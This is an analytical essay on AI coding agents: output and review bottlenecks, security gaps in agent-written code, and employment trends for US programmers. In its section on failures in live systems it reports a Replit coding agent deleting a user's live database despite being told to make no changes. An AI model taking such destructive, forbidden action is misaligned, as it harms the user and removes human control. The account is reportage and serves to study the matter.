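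The formula also holds human effort fixed at every step, but a sensible manager would move some of the time engineers save on writing code into reviewing it. At the customer-support company, the number of reviewers grew by half. Extra human effort raises the formula's result, so the true ceiling is higher than these calculations suggest, though nobody has measured by how much.

### A lasting limit or a slow adjustment?

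In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Companies had been buying computers for years with little measurable gain in productivity. A study by He and colleagues compares this with the company they studied, and notes that the computing investments of the 1970s to 1990s paid off only after firms had also reorganised their work, trained people and let lower-level staff make more decisions. On this view, faster coding will lead to more software releases, but after a delay.

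AI has already produced a similar dip in American manufacturing. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021 and found that factories using AI became less productive at first and gained later. In the meantime, the factories built up stocks of half-finished goods, much like a backlog of unreviewed pull requests, and older businesses suffered most. Age seems to matter in software too. At the customer-support company, AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the newer projects also used more modern technology, which may explain the difference instead.

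The short span of the data is another reason to wait before judging. Demirer and colleagues had barely a year of data on agents, and code is released weeks or months after it is written. In their data, the effect on releases grew gradually, with no jump at adoption.

But firms got their returns from computers by changing how they worked, and waiting alone would presumably not have produced them. Similarly, in a study by He and colleagues, how much a developer had used AI predicted the gain better than how many months had passed since they started using it.

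The studies disagree about whether better models also increase the gain. Among the earliest adopters of Claude Code, Demirer and colleagues found that the effect on commits levelled off, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Early autocomplete users, whose model stayed the same throughout, showed no such rise. This suggests that the rise came from better models and that practice mattered little. A study by He and colleagues tested three model releases, including Opus 4.5, and found that AI users didn't pull further ahead of non-users after any of them. That result deserves limited weight, because few non-users were left by then and the test would miss an improvement that reached everyone at once. The rise in the GitHub data is clearer. But neither test measures software releases, and a better model that writes more code faster only increases $A$.

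Firms can do something about $H$. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports Demirer's view that companies still run on procedures designed before AI. Demirer advises them to make teams smaller and move people to the end of the chain, where they merge, release and maintain software. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, makes the related point that having AI is different from knowing where to use it. None of this requires a new model, so the part of the gap that comes from bad organisation should close.

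Other parts of the process may not get faster. Even if better coding agents let the company ship twice as many features, salon owners will still have one evening a week to learn them, and someone will still have to decide which features are worth building.

Review lies somewhere in between. The customer-support company cut its total waiting times by sending fewer changes through human review, but that review remained slow. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of its pull requests with a real human review took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold rose to 114 hours at its worst and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Whether sending fewer changes to human reviewers is like the reorganisation that eventually made computers productive, or an omission that will cause problems later, depends on whether the AI reviewers catch what the human ones used to.

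## Why is skilled review still needed, and can machines do it?

Tests cover only what someone thought to check. A reviewer reads the change and asks whether it does what the requester wanted, whether it fits the design of the rest of the product, whether a stranger could abuse it, and whether an engineer who has never seen it could safely alter it in two years. Whoever approves a change also takes on some responsibility for it.

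*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites research in which most of the defects that reviewers found made code harder to understand or change, without visibly affecting what the program did. Farrag also studied 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests. In 6.5% of them, the reviewer pointed to existing code that the agent hadn't touched. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed many such comments. In one case, an agent had edited some documentation, and the reviewer replied that people more commonly used a different function, defined in another file. Reviewers pointed to existing code more often in larger projects, and the pattern was similar for pull requests by people, so newcomers to a project, whether people or agents, seem to need this help.

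### A patch that works and should go back

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, give a small example from a program written in C++. The program printed warnings from many places in its code. The task was to send all of them through one new function, LOG_WARNING, which would add the word "warning:" and always print to "standard error", the channel that programs use to report problems. In C++ that channel is called std::cerr. Some warnings run over several lines, and the maintainers wanted those written in this form:

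```
LOG_WARNING() << "This will delete your files.\n"
              << "There is no way back.\n";
```

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used this form instead:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "This will delete your files.\n";
std::cerr     << "There is no way back.\n";
```

The user sees the same two lines either way, so a test that compares the output passes both versions. But suppose the project decides next year to send warnings to a log file, and an engineer changes LOG_WARNING to do that. The function exists largely so that such a change can be made in one place. With the agent's version, the first line of each warning goes to the file and the rest still goes to the screen. The engineer has to work out why, then find every place where the agent did the same thing.

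The benchmark counts this as grounds for rejecting the patch. Someone already looking at the change can fix the problem in a minute, but an engineer who runs into it a year later will need much longer.

### What maintainers did with patches that passed

In March, METR (2026) published a study of how often maintainers would refuse patches that pass SWE-bench's checks. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches, 265 of which had passed the automatic checks. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. METR told them to ignore missing tests, an instruction that favoured the models.

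Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also showed them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of those. METR treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model whose patches they would merge 34% of the time scores 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the checks.

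Reviewers rejected some patches over style or the project's conventions, and others because they broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem. Claude Opus 4 got hardly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many tasks where the older model failed the checks, Opus 4's patches fell short only on code quality.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas the human patches had already been through review. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do, and expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems.

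The models METR tested are now old, and newer ones do better by a similar standard. FrontierCode, the benchmark that includes the warning task, gives a patch zero if it fails any requirement that the project's maintainers consider essential. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on its 100 hardest tasks. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on a revised version, which Cognition then replaced with the harder FrontierCode 2.0. The versions differ too much to calculate an exact rate of progress, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the benchmark "not enough info". Still, the revisions are unlikely to account for all of the improvement.

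The share of agents' pull requests accepted on GitHub depends heavily on who decides. GitHub Copilot's rate is 45% in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) and 68% in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, which counts only closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agents' fixes for slow code. Projects that had previously merged at most 40% of agents' pull requests accepted 33% of the fixes, and projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%.

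A rejected pull request doesn't always mean that the agent failed. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) started from 9,799 pull requests that agents had submitted and that had some human comment. Projects had rejected 37% of them, and the researchers read 353 of the rejected ones closely. In 35.7% of those, the agent had clearly failed, for instance by submitting code that broke the tests. Another 31.2% were closed for reasons such as duplicate work or inactivity, and 33.1% gave no reason. So the agent had clearly failed in roughly 13% of all the pull requests, or 25% if every unexplained rejection was also its fault, which is well below the 37% rejection rate. However, 79.1% of the merged pull requests they read showed no revision in response to a reviewer, and the record doesn't show how carefully anyone had reviewed them.

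### Security

A security hole usually doesn't affect ordinary use, so tests of ordinary use miss it. Suppose the salon company's agent builds a feature that lets clients reschedule their bookings, and each booking's number appears in the web address. The feature passes every test, but a client can change the number in the address and reschedule a stranger's booking, because the request never said that clients may reschedule only their own.

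Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested this kind of omission on a large scale. They took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each, and asked agents to write it again from a description of what it should do that never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the program worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it. The six models produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the highest share with code that was both working and secure was only 25.1%, from Claude Fable 5. The models almost never wrote secure code when the weakness depended on an unstated rule, like the one about whose booking it is.

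These tasks are harder than ordinary work because the researchers favoured complicated cases, and in each one a human programmer had already made the mistake. The one-in-four figure is therefore not an estimate of how much agent-written code is safe, but it does show that agents can't yet be relied on to notice a danger that nobody mentions.

Other tests had similar results. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a research review, describes a benchmark in which attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked correctly. It also describes an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to think their code was secure.

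Agents can also introduce vulnerabilities by copying old code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), agents worked on real C and C++ projects that already contained either a secure or an insecure version of similar code. The share of secure results was 35.4% lower when the existing code was insecure. Warning the agents about that code reduced the copying but didn't stop it. An engineer who has worked on a product for years often knows which old files not to copy.

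The best evidence on the other side is *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), which compared agents' and people's pull requests on popular GitHub projects from December 2024 to July 2025. A search for risky patterns, such as passwords written into the code, found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the people's. Projects undid 6.1% of the merged changes from OpenAI's Codex within 90 days, compared with 11.5% of those by people and 14.5% of Devin's.

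I think these findings are compatible. Kraishan's search looks for suspicious text, so it would miss code that simply fails to check whose booking it is. People also chose which tasks to give agents, and may have kept the delicate work for themselves. Agents seem to avoid textbook mistakes at least as well as people do, but they also seem to miss dangers that come from a product's own rules.

### Failures in live systems

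In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying it out, although he had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. The agent could delete the data only because nothing blocked its access to the live database. Code review wouldn't have prevented the deletion, because the agent ran the command without submitting it for approval.

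Other failures are harder to notice. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, about Cognition's use of its models, describes a database migration that an earlier Claude model technically finished but with a series of subtle bugs added. According to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*, a survey of nearly 5,000 technology workers by Google's DORA research team found that teams using more AI were more likely to have to withdraw or patch software after release. This is a correlation, and teams under pressure may both use more AI and release more carelessly. The finding also seems somewhat at odds with the flat revert rate at the customer-support company, though withdrawing a release is not quite the same as undoing a change.

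Narayanan and Kapoor regard the deleted databases as "man bites dog" stories, which spread because they are unusual. They may be right, but the news can also underreport failures. A company that undercharges its customers for six months because of an agent's bug has good reason to keep quiet about it. Narayanan and Kapoor call the lack of data on poorly supervised AI in high-stakes work a critical gap.

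### The argument that people will stay

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the work into deciding, executing and delivering. They think AI has already removed most of the work of executing, so they predict that making it instant and perfect would change little. They argue that deciding and delivering are hard to automate for reasons that better models won't remove.

They argue that once AI can make some kind of decision well, every competitor can have that decision made just as cheaply, so it stops being an advantage. In their view, people then move on to harder decisions, which don't run out because software keeps getting more complex. They draw on *No Silver Bullet*, an essay in which the computer scientist Fred Brooks argued 40 years ago that tools can remove the difficulties of writing a program down, but that working out exactly what it should do is hard in itself.

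On delivery, they argue that today's AI is so unreliable that a company shipping important code without testing and understanding it would be risking its existence. They add that if AI does become reliable, societies can still choose to keep people answerable for software through law, liability and professional norms. The engineer would then be like a crane operator, who controls the load while the machine lifts it.

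The first point is about present systems, so it could stop being true, though the security results support it for now. The second is about what people could choose, so it is a weak basis for predicting what companies will do. A firm that skips review releases software sooner, and liability deters it only if the people harmed can trace the harm to the code.

A person can also be accountable for code without reading it. The head of the salon company is already accountable for thousands of files she has never opened. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that someone at the company has to understand the system, or nobody can tell her whether it is safe to ship. That seems right to me, but it doesn't settle how many such people she needs or whether they have to read every change. The essay argues more convincingly that some skilled people will remain than that most will.

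### Can machines do the reviewing?

AI reviewers already read most of the changes at the customer-support company, but there is little evidence on how good they are. Farrag cites a study in which AI-written review comments led to changes less often than human ones, possibly because the comments were worse or because programmers pay less attention to a machine. *CWE-bench* (2026), a new benchmark, should give a better answer. It plants 185 kinds of flaws in real projects, and the agent must find and repair them with no hint of where to look. This is much closer to a reviewer's job than fixing a known flaw.

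There are already signs that machines can find faults that people miss. When Cognition checked the tasks for its newest benchmark, an agent discovered a security hole in code that the project's own people had merged, and human reviewers confirmed it. The checks often found subtle faults in merged human code, and in 80% of the tasks Cognition's reference solution differs from the code the project accepted. Human review is imperfect, and a machine only has to do it as well as the colleague it would replace, who may be tired.

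A machine reviewer may have the same blind spots as the machine that wrote the code. Suppose a reviewer catches 70 of 100 faulty changes. A second reviewer who is equally good but looks for different things catches 70% of the remaining 30, so nine get through. If the second reviewer misses exactly what the first one missed, all 30 get through. Nobody seems to have measured how much the mistakes of AI authors and AI reviewers overlap. Wu and colleagues' benchmark used three versions of each task, which differed in how much code the agent had to write. Claude Fable 5 wrote secure code on a quarter of the tasks, but no model protected more than 12% of the vulnerable spots in all three versions. Many of the failures therefore come from inconsistency, and another pass by a machine might catch some of them.

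Companies can also turn more of the reviewer's questions into automatic checks, as FrontierCode does. Besides running ordinary tests, it checks that a patch stays within the files it should touch, and that the agent's new tests fail on the old, broken code, because tests that pass there aren't testing the fix. A language model then judges readability and design against written criteria. But maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, much of it putting their standards into words. That would be far too long for a single change, but it could be worthwhile for a rule that applies to the next thousand.

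A test tries some inputs, whereas a formal proof establishes that a program follows its specification for every possible input, and a computer can check the proof. Agents that could write such proofs would leave reviewers with much less code to read, but someone would still have to check that the specification is right. For example, an agent could prove that the salon program charges a deposit every time a client moves a booking, and the program would still overcharge customers of the one chain that never takes a second deposit.

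### Firms that read less of the code

A few firms have handed much of their code review to machines. In February 2026 OpenAI described a product that its engineers had built in five months without writing any code by hand. Agents wrote about a million lines and did nearly all of the reviewing. People could review the pull requests but didn't have to. At first the team spent every Friday cleaning up bad code, and then it wrote down its standards as rules that agents could apply. OpenAI sells the agent it used, and the team started with an empty project, so it had no old code to deal with.

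Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank, tried something similar on an existing system. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes how one engineer with AI agents built a digital signature service that the bank had planned for a team of four. The engineer reviewed everything the AI wrote for the business rules. Devin worked unsupervised on the routine parts, such as connections to other systems, and its code had to pass automatic checks for security and test coverage. A person still tried out each finished feature before it went live.

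The project took nine weeks instead of the planned eighteen and cut direct staffing costs by more than 85%. The engineer accepted 90% of the AI's code on first review. Human testers found one defect, and none had appeared after release.

This is one project, and several of the people reporting it work for the bank, but it is the most useful case here because the account is specific about what made it work. The engineer had more than eight years' experience, four of them with the bank's own systems, and that knowledge replaced the checks that teammates would have made. Most of the rework came from old, undocumented connections between systems. Each piece of work still took 15 to 20 days from start to finish even as output rose, probably because that time depended mainly on approvals and handovers.

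So the bank needed fewer people, and the one who remained had to be unusually good. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that understanding is important, but it is evidence against the idea that the need for understanding will keep the number of engineers from falling.

### Who will review later?

The Itaú engineer joined the bank about four years before the project. A firm that stops hiring beginners now would notice few effects at first, but would start to run short of engineers with that much experience around 2030. If the salon company loses a tenth of its 90 engineers each year and replaces none, it will have about 39 after eight years. It could hire experienced people from other firms, but only if those firms are still training them.

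People learn to read code by practicing. Farrag cites research showing that the share of a reviewer's comments that are useful rises over their first year, and that software has more defects after release when more of its reviewers lack expertise in the part they are reviewing. Review also passes on knowledge of the project, so a company that uses a machine to review changes instead avoids the delay but loses some of that training.

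AI help can get in the way of learning, according to an experiment that Anthropic published in January 2026. Software engineers solved a task using a code library that was new to them, some with AI and some without. Those with AI were slightly faster, but the difference could have been due to chance. They scored 17% lower on a quiz about the library afterwards, and the gap was widest on questions about debugging, the part of the job closest to review. Scientific American reports that engineers who asked the AI questions generally did better than those who just had it write the code.

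Anthropic sells coding agents, so it had no commercial reason to find this result. But the experiment measured only what people learned in one sitting, so it can't show that experienced engineers lose skills they already have, or that the gap lasts. An engineer who uses a library every day for a year may learn it anyway. Knowing a library's details may also become less important, as happened with machine code, which few programmers today could write by hand. The debugging result is harder to dismiss, because somebody has to notice when the agent is wrong.

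Beginners may also be losing a less formal way into programming. Many have learned by contributing to open-source projects, where experienced developers correct their work. A 2025 working paper from Harvard Business School found that open-source developers with AI spent more of their time writing code and less managing projects, which includes reviewing other people's contributions. Manuel Hoffmann, a co-author, told Scientific American that developers now have less need to interact with others. He doesn't think this is necessarily bad, and for developers who already know a project it may not be.

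## Have programmers lost jobs to AI?

In the United States, some beginning programmers have probably lost jobs to AI, mostly because firms hired fewer of them. Programmers as a whole have not so far, and their number is still growing, though much more slowly than before 2022.

*Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) puts the number of US software developers at a record 2.5 million in February 2026, more than 400,000 above the level of November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Official figures seem to contradict this. *Good Night, and Good Luck* (Pallás, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 2.48 million people in "computer systems design and related services" in March 2023 and 2.36 million in September 2026, a fall of 5%.

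The two totals count different groups and are close only by coincidence. Bessen counts people in an occupation, including developers who work for a bank. The Bureau counts everyone in an industry, which consists largely of firms that build software for other companies, so its figure includes those firms' accountants and sales staff. *AI and Coder Employment*, by the Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026), reports that fewer than half of the people in that industry write code and that about two-thirds of the country's coders work elsewhere.

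Crane and Soto studied a wider group than Bessen did. They included every occupation for which programming is an important skill, such as web developers and network administrators, about 5.8 million jobs. The group grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and has grown by about 1% a year since. Part of the slowdown affected all jobs in the industries where coders work. To separate that out, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if every industry had kept the same proportion of them as it grew or shrank. Since ChatGPT, the actual number of coders has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly than the calculated number, leaving roughly 500,000 fewer jobs after three years.

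The estimate of 500,000 missing coders is not a count of jobs destroyed by AI. Many of those coders will have found other work, and AI wasn't the only thing to affect coders after 2022. The estimate also depends on who counts as a coder, since about half of the results lose statistical significance when the definition changes. The faster growth that Bessen found may partly reflect job titles, because the number of people called "computer programmer" has been shrinking for decades.

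Pay shows little sign of trouble. Crane and Soto found no break in coders' average wages in 2022, and Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported that advertised pay in software development was rising by 2.1% a year in December 2025. But averages can mislead. If a firm employs ten engineers on $150,000 and five beginners on $90,000, the average is $130,000. If it stops replacing beginners who leave, the average rises towards $150,000 without anyone getting a raise.

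About 7.1% of recent computer science and computer engineering graduates are unemployed, according to the Associated Press' *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026), and graduates in philosophy and art history are more likely to have a job. The Associated Press attributes part of the unemployment to the huge number of students who enrolled during the coding boom. A glut of graduates would raise unemployment, but the number of young developers in work has also fallen, and a glut wouldn't by itself cause that.

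### Postings up 15%, young developers down 20%

Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying* (October 2026) put both figures in its headline, though they come from different places and cover different periods.

The 15% rise is from a July 2026 analysis by Indeed Hiring Lab, which counted US advertisements for software developers from late February 2025, when Anthropic introduced Claude Code. Advertisements for all jobs fell by 7% over the same period. The starting date makes a big difference. Pallás started from May 2025 and found a rise of 28% by 9 October 2026. Both rises begin near the bottom of a deep fall, and in June 2026 advertisements for software developers were still 27.5% below their February 2020 level.

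The 20% figure comes from Stanford University's yearly AI Index, which reported in April 2026 that employment among developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by that much "since 2024". Sivan's newsletter about an earlier Stanford payroll study also gives a 20% fall for that age group, but from October 2022 to July 2025. If the AI Index took its number from that study, the fall began about two years earlier than its wording suggests, and much of it came before coding agents were good enough to rely on.

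The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, updated on 21 October 2026, still shows a large fall in employment since November 2022 for developers aged 22 to 25, modest falls for the next-youngest groups, and growth for everyone older.

Job postings can rise while employment falls if firms still hire fewer people than leave. Suppose a firm has 100 developers and ten leave each year. It used to advertise ten jobs a year, cut that to six, and now advertises seven. Its postings have risen by 17%, but it is still shrinking by three developers a year. Some postings also never lead to a hire. Pallás cites an estimate by Greenhouse, which sells recruiting software, that 18% to 22% of the advertisements on its platform were for jobs that nobody intended to fill.

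Senior roles also made up 71% of the growth in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title made up 37%, with some overlap. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 47% of software postings mentioned AI in April 2026. So postings can rise while young developers' employment falls, and both may have the same cause.

Evidence from other countries is thinner and mixed. In Denmark, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found little effect of generative AI on workers' pay or employment. In the United Kingdom, *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (Klein Teeselink, 2025) linked AI exposure to falling junior employment. Both studies date from 2025, so they cover hardly any of the period in which firms have relied on coding agents. Indeed compared job postings in six large developed economies from January 2025 to June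 2026 and found that the share for software jobs rose in all but Germany and France. Indeed suggests that English-speaking countries adopted agents earlier, but the share can also rise because other hiring is weak, as it was in the United States.

### The payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence on young workers. It uses records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. The August 2026 version follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using ratings of how many of each job's tasks a language model could help with. Software development is in the most exposed group, along with customer service.

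Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups grew by about 10%. The study's headline figure is a 19% shortfall in the exposed jobs, compared with where employment would be if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). About half of the shortfall is growth that the exposed jobs missed, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of young people lost their jobs. The figure is also not specific to programmers.

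Workers over 30 show no comparable gap. The shortfall comes from reduced hiring, since people in jobs exposed to AI didn't leave or lose them at a higher rate than others. Base pay didn't diverge much either, though the payroll data omit bonuses and shares, which are an important part of pay in software.

The shortfall widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% a year later. Earlier versions reported 13% and then 16%, but those figures can't be compared directly with the 19% because they adjusted for whatever else was happening to each firm, and the new measure doesn't.

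Brynjolfsson and colleagues also examined which kind of AI use goes with the decline. Anthropic publishes data on whether people hand tasks over entirely to its Claude models or work on them together with Claude. Young workers' employment had grown about ten percentage points more slowly for each standard deviation increase in handing tasks over. The effect shrank with each older age group. Working together with Claude was not linked to slower growth. Anthropic sells AI and its data describe only its own customers, but it has no obvious commercial reason to want this result.

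The criticisms are serious, and the researchers report most of them in the paper:

- **Education.** When they compare only occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups halves, from 18 points to 9. In a second sample it shrinks from 19 points to 6 and could be due to chance. This may mean that something else went wrong for young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. It may also mean that AI is best at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.
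- **Other data.** The American Community Survey, a large official survey, shows a gap of only 2 points between 2022 and 2024, against 13 in the payroll data. For programmers this matters less than it seems to. In professional, information and financial firms the two sources nearly agree, at 21 and 23 points, and most of the disagreement is in schools, hospitals and government.
- **Timing.** Exposed and less exposed jobs were already moving apart before ChatGPT. In Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a reply to critics, the researchers accepted that once they adjust for each firm's circumstances, the decline becomes significant only in 2024. They attribute the earlier falls at least partly to other causes.

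In the August version, the researchers improved how they match jobs to exposure ratings, and the estimates that adjust for firms became more sensitive to small choices in the method. They present their results as descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

### Junior jobs at firms that adopted AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms instead of occupations. It uses LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms, from 2015 to early 2025. A firm counts as an adopter if it has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, making up 3.7% of the sample but about 16% of its employment.

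Until the end of 2022, junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel. In the latest version of Hosseini and Lichtinger's paper, from May 2026, junior employment at adopters then drops by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters, while senior employment keeps rising. The drop is similar when they compare juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that affected the whole firm equally. It is concentrated in the jobs most exposed to AI. Adopters also stopped listing tasks that AI can do in their junior job advertisements, but not in their senior ones.

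Firms that adopted AI hired about four fewer juniors a quarter than they would have otherwise. About one fewer junior also left each quarter, so the net loss was around three. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the hiring drop as 80% of the earlier average of five hires a quarter. If that average covers all the firms in the sample, the percentage is too high for the adopters, which are much larger than the other firms and presumably hired many more than five.

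Junior employment began to drop in the first quarter of 2023, when no firm could have handed much of a junior's job to ChatGPT, so the drop is hard to explain simply as automation. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research makes the same objection to this whole line of research. Hosseini and Lichtinger reply that firms may have stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. They have no direct evidence of what managers expected, though mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors tripled between late 2022 and mid-2023.

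When the change is dated instead from each firm's first advertisement for AI staff, the number of juniors starts to fall about two quarters later and is down 8% after two years. A shock that hit every firm at once, such as higher interest rates, wouldn't naturally produce that pattern. But firms choose when to adopt AI, and one that has already decided to rely on a smaller, more senior staff may advertise for an AI specialist as part of the same plan.

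Chen and Stratton found no detectable change in staff numbers after firms adopted agents, but their estimate for engineers couldn't rule out a fall of up to 13.8%. A 9% fall among juniors alone would therefore not have shown up.

### Why hiring falls before anyone is dismissed

Firms can shrink by not replacing people who leave. Narayanan and Kapoor say this also spares them severance pay and damage to morale. About nine of the salon-software company's 90 engineers leave each year, so if its managers think agents will let them get by with 81, they can reach that number by not hiring for a year.

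Uncertainty is another reason for firms to wait. Crane and Soto note that hiring and firing both cost money, so a firm that thinks it may soon need fewer coders will often do neither for a while. Hiring can therefore fall because of a forecast, before AI has saved any labor. If the forecast was wrong, hiring should recover, and Hosseini and Lichtinger say the same about their own result.

A hiring slowdown shows up first among young engineers, even if nobody is dismissed. For example, a company might have twelve engineers aged 22 to 25, three of each age, and hire three 22-year-olds a year. If it cuts that to one, two years later it will have one engineer aged 22, one aged 23, and three each aged 24 and 25. The group will have shrunk by a third, from twelve to eight, because six engineers will have turned 26 and joined the older group while only two were hired.

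Anything that slows hiring will reduce employment among young workers, so a fall in their employment doesn't show that AI caused it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the same gap between exposed and less exposed jobs appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where the two kinds of job depend on new entrants to a more similar extent. This strengthens their case, but it doesn't explain what slowed hiring in the exposed jobs.

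### What else could have slowed hiring

Several things happened to software companies at about the same time. They differ in when they should have slowed hiring, when hiring should recover, and which workers should be affected.

| Cause | When it should bite | Whom it should hit |
|---|---|---|
| Too much hiring in the pandemic | From 2022, until staffing is back on trend | Software firms, beginners first |
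| Higher interest rates | From March 2022, easing as rates fall | Work that pays off years later, at any age |
| Tax on research spending | From 2022, easing after July 2025 | Developers, but not customer service staff |
| Offshoring | From 2020, with no clear end | Jobs that people can do from anywhere, at any age |
| Remote work | From 2020, with no clear end | Beginners, who learn from colleagues nearby |
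| AI | From 2023 at the earliest, growing as tools improve | Beginners in jobs where AI can take over tasks |

Pandemic hiring explains much of the crash in postings. Software postings peaked on 28 February 2022 at 2.3 times their pre-pandemic level, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low* (2025) notes that no other sector had more than doubled. By the day ChatGPT came out, software postings had fallen 39% from that peak. AI can hardly have caused any of this early decline, which by Pallás's count was 53% of the whole fall. Crane and Soto found that employment in industries with many coders is now about where its pre-pandemic growth would have put it.

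However, the fall has been larger than a correction of the earlier boom would explain. In the payroll data, young workers in the most exposed jobs gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020. They have since lost about 30, roughly 17 more than they gained. Most of that extra fall came after November 2022, and it was still going on in 2026.

Interest rates rose from close to zero to 5.33% in about a year and a half, starting two weeks after job postings peaked. Software is sensitive to rates because firms pay engineers today for products that earn money years later, and higher rates make those later earnings worth less now. The timing fits the start of the slump very well but the later years badly, because the gap for young workers kept widening after rates had peaked and come down. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how strongly interest rates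 had affected each occupation in the past, their estimate barely changed, from 17.9 points to 17.8. That test is weaker than it looks, since its measure of rate sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries such as construction and manufacturing.

Before a tax change in 2022, a US company could deduct developers' salaries from its profits in the year it paid them. Afterwards it had to spread the deduction over five years. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers had no profit to tax under the old rule. Under the new one it could deduct at most $200,000 in the first year, so it owed tax on at least $800,000. At the federal rate of 21%, the bill was at least $168,000, roughly what one developer costs.

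Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025. Postings have recovered since then, as the tax explanation predicts, but the recovery began before the change. Research on the earlier rule is thin and contradictory. Crane and Soto cite one study that found lower research spending and another that found no fall in firms' own research. They also found that growth in coder employment slowed in industries where few people write code, which the tax should have affected less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap when they leave out computer occupations, which shows that the tax can't explain the problem for young workers in other exposed jobs, but not how much it contributed to the problem for programmers.

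There is hardly any direct evidence on offshoring. If it were the main cause, young workers should have fallen behind only in jobs exposed to AI that can be done remotely, but the payroll data show the same gap in jobs that can't, such as bank teller and receptionist. That is a weak test for programmers, whose work can easily move abroad. A good test would track American firms' hiring in countries such as India, but Indeed's comparison covers only large developed economies.

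Remote work is a stronger rival explanation because it could also reduce hiring of beginners in particular. If they learn less when their colleagues are at home, hiring them is worth less. Using online profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and falling junior employment weakens considerably once they allow for working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison with payroll data and found that the gap narrowed only from 18 points to about 15. The two teams used different data and defined "junior" differently, and nobody has yet settled which result is closer to the truth.

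Given the dates, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom are the most likely causes of the slump of 2022 and 2023. AI becomes a more plausible cause from 2024. Crane and Soto's gap widens noticeably only in the middle of that year, and the payroll gap becomes significant in 2024 once the researchers adjust for firms. The timing is therefore similar in two quite different datasets, and by then firms had had time to try the tools and budget around them.

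### Would cheaper software mean more programmers?

Bessen argues that demand for software has grown faster than developers' productivity. Between 2003 and 2025, the amount of software produced per developer rose by 150%, and the number of developers rose too, because people wanted much more software as it got cheaper and better. Productivity has grown by 6.0% a year since 2022, compared with 3.9% before. Output has grown by about 9.3% a year. At those rates, the industry needs about 3% more developers each year (1.093 / 1.06 ≈ 1.031).

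Economists describe how strongly buyers respond to a lower price by the elasticity of demand, written $\varepsilon$. An elasticity of 2 means that a 1% fall in price brings about 2% more sales. If $L_0$ programmers were enough before, and each now produces $A$ times as much, the number needed is

$$L = L_0 \cdot \frac{(P_0/P)^{\varepsilon}}{A}$$

where $P_0/P$ is how many times cheaper software has become. The top of the fraction is how much more software people buy, and the bottom is how much less labour each piece takes.

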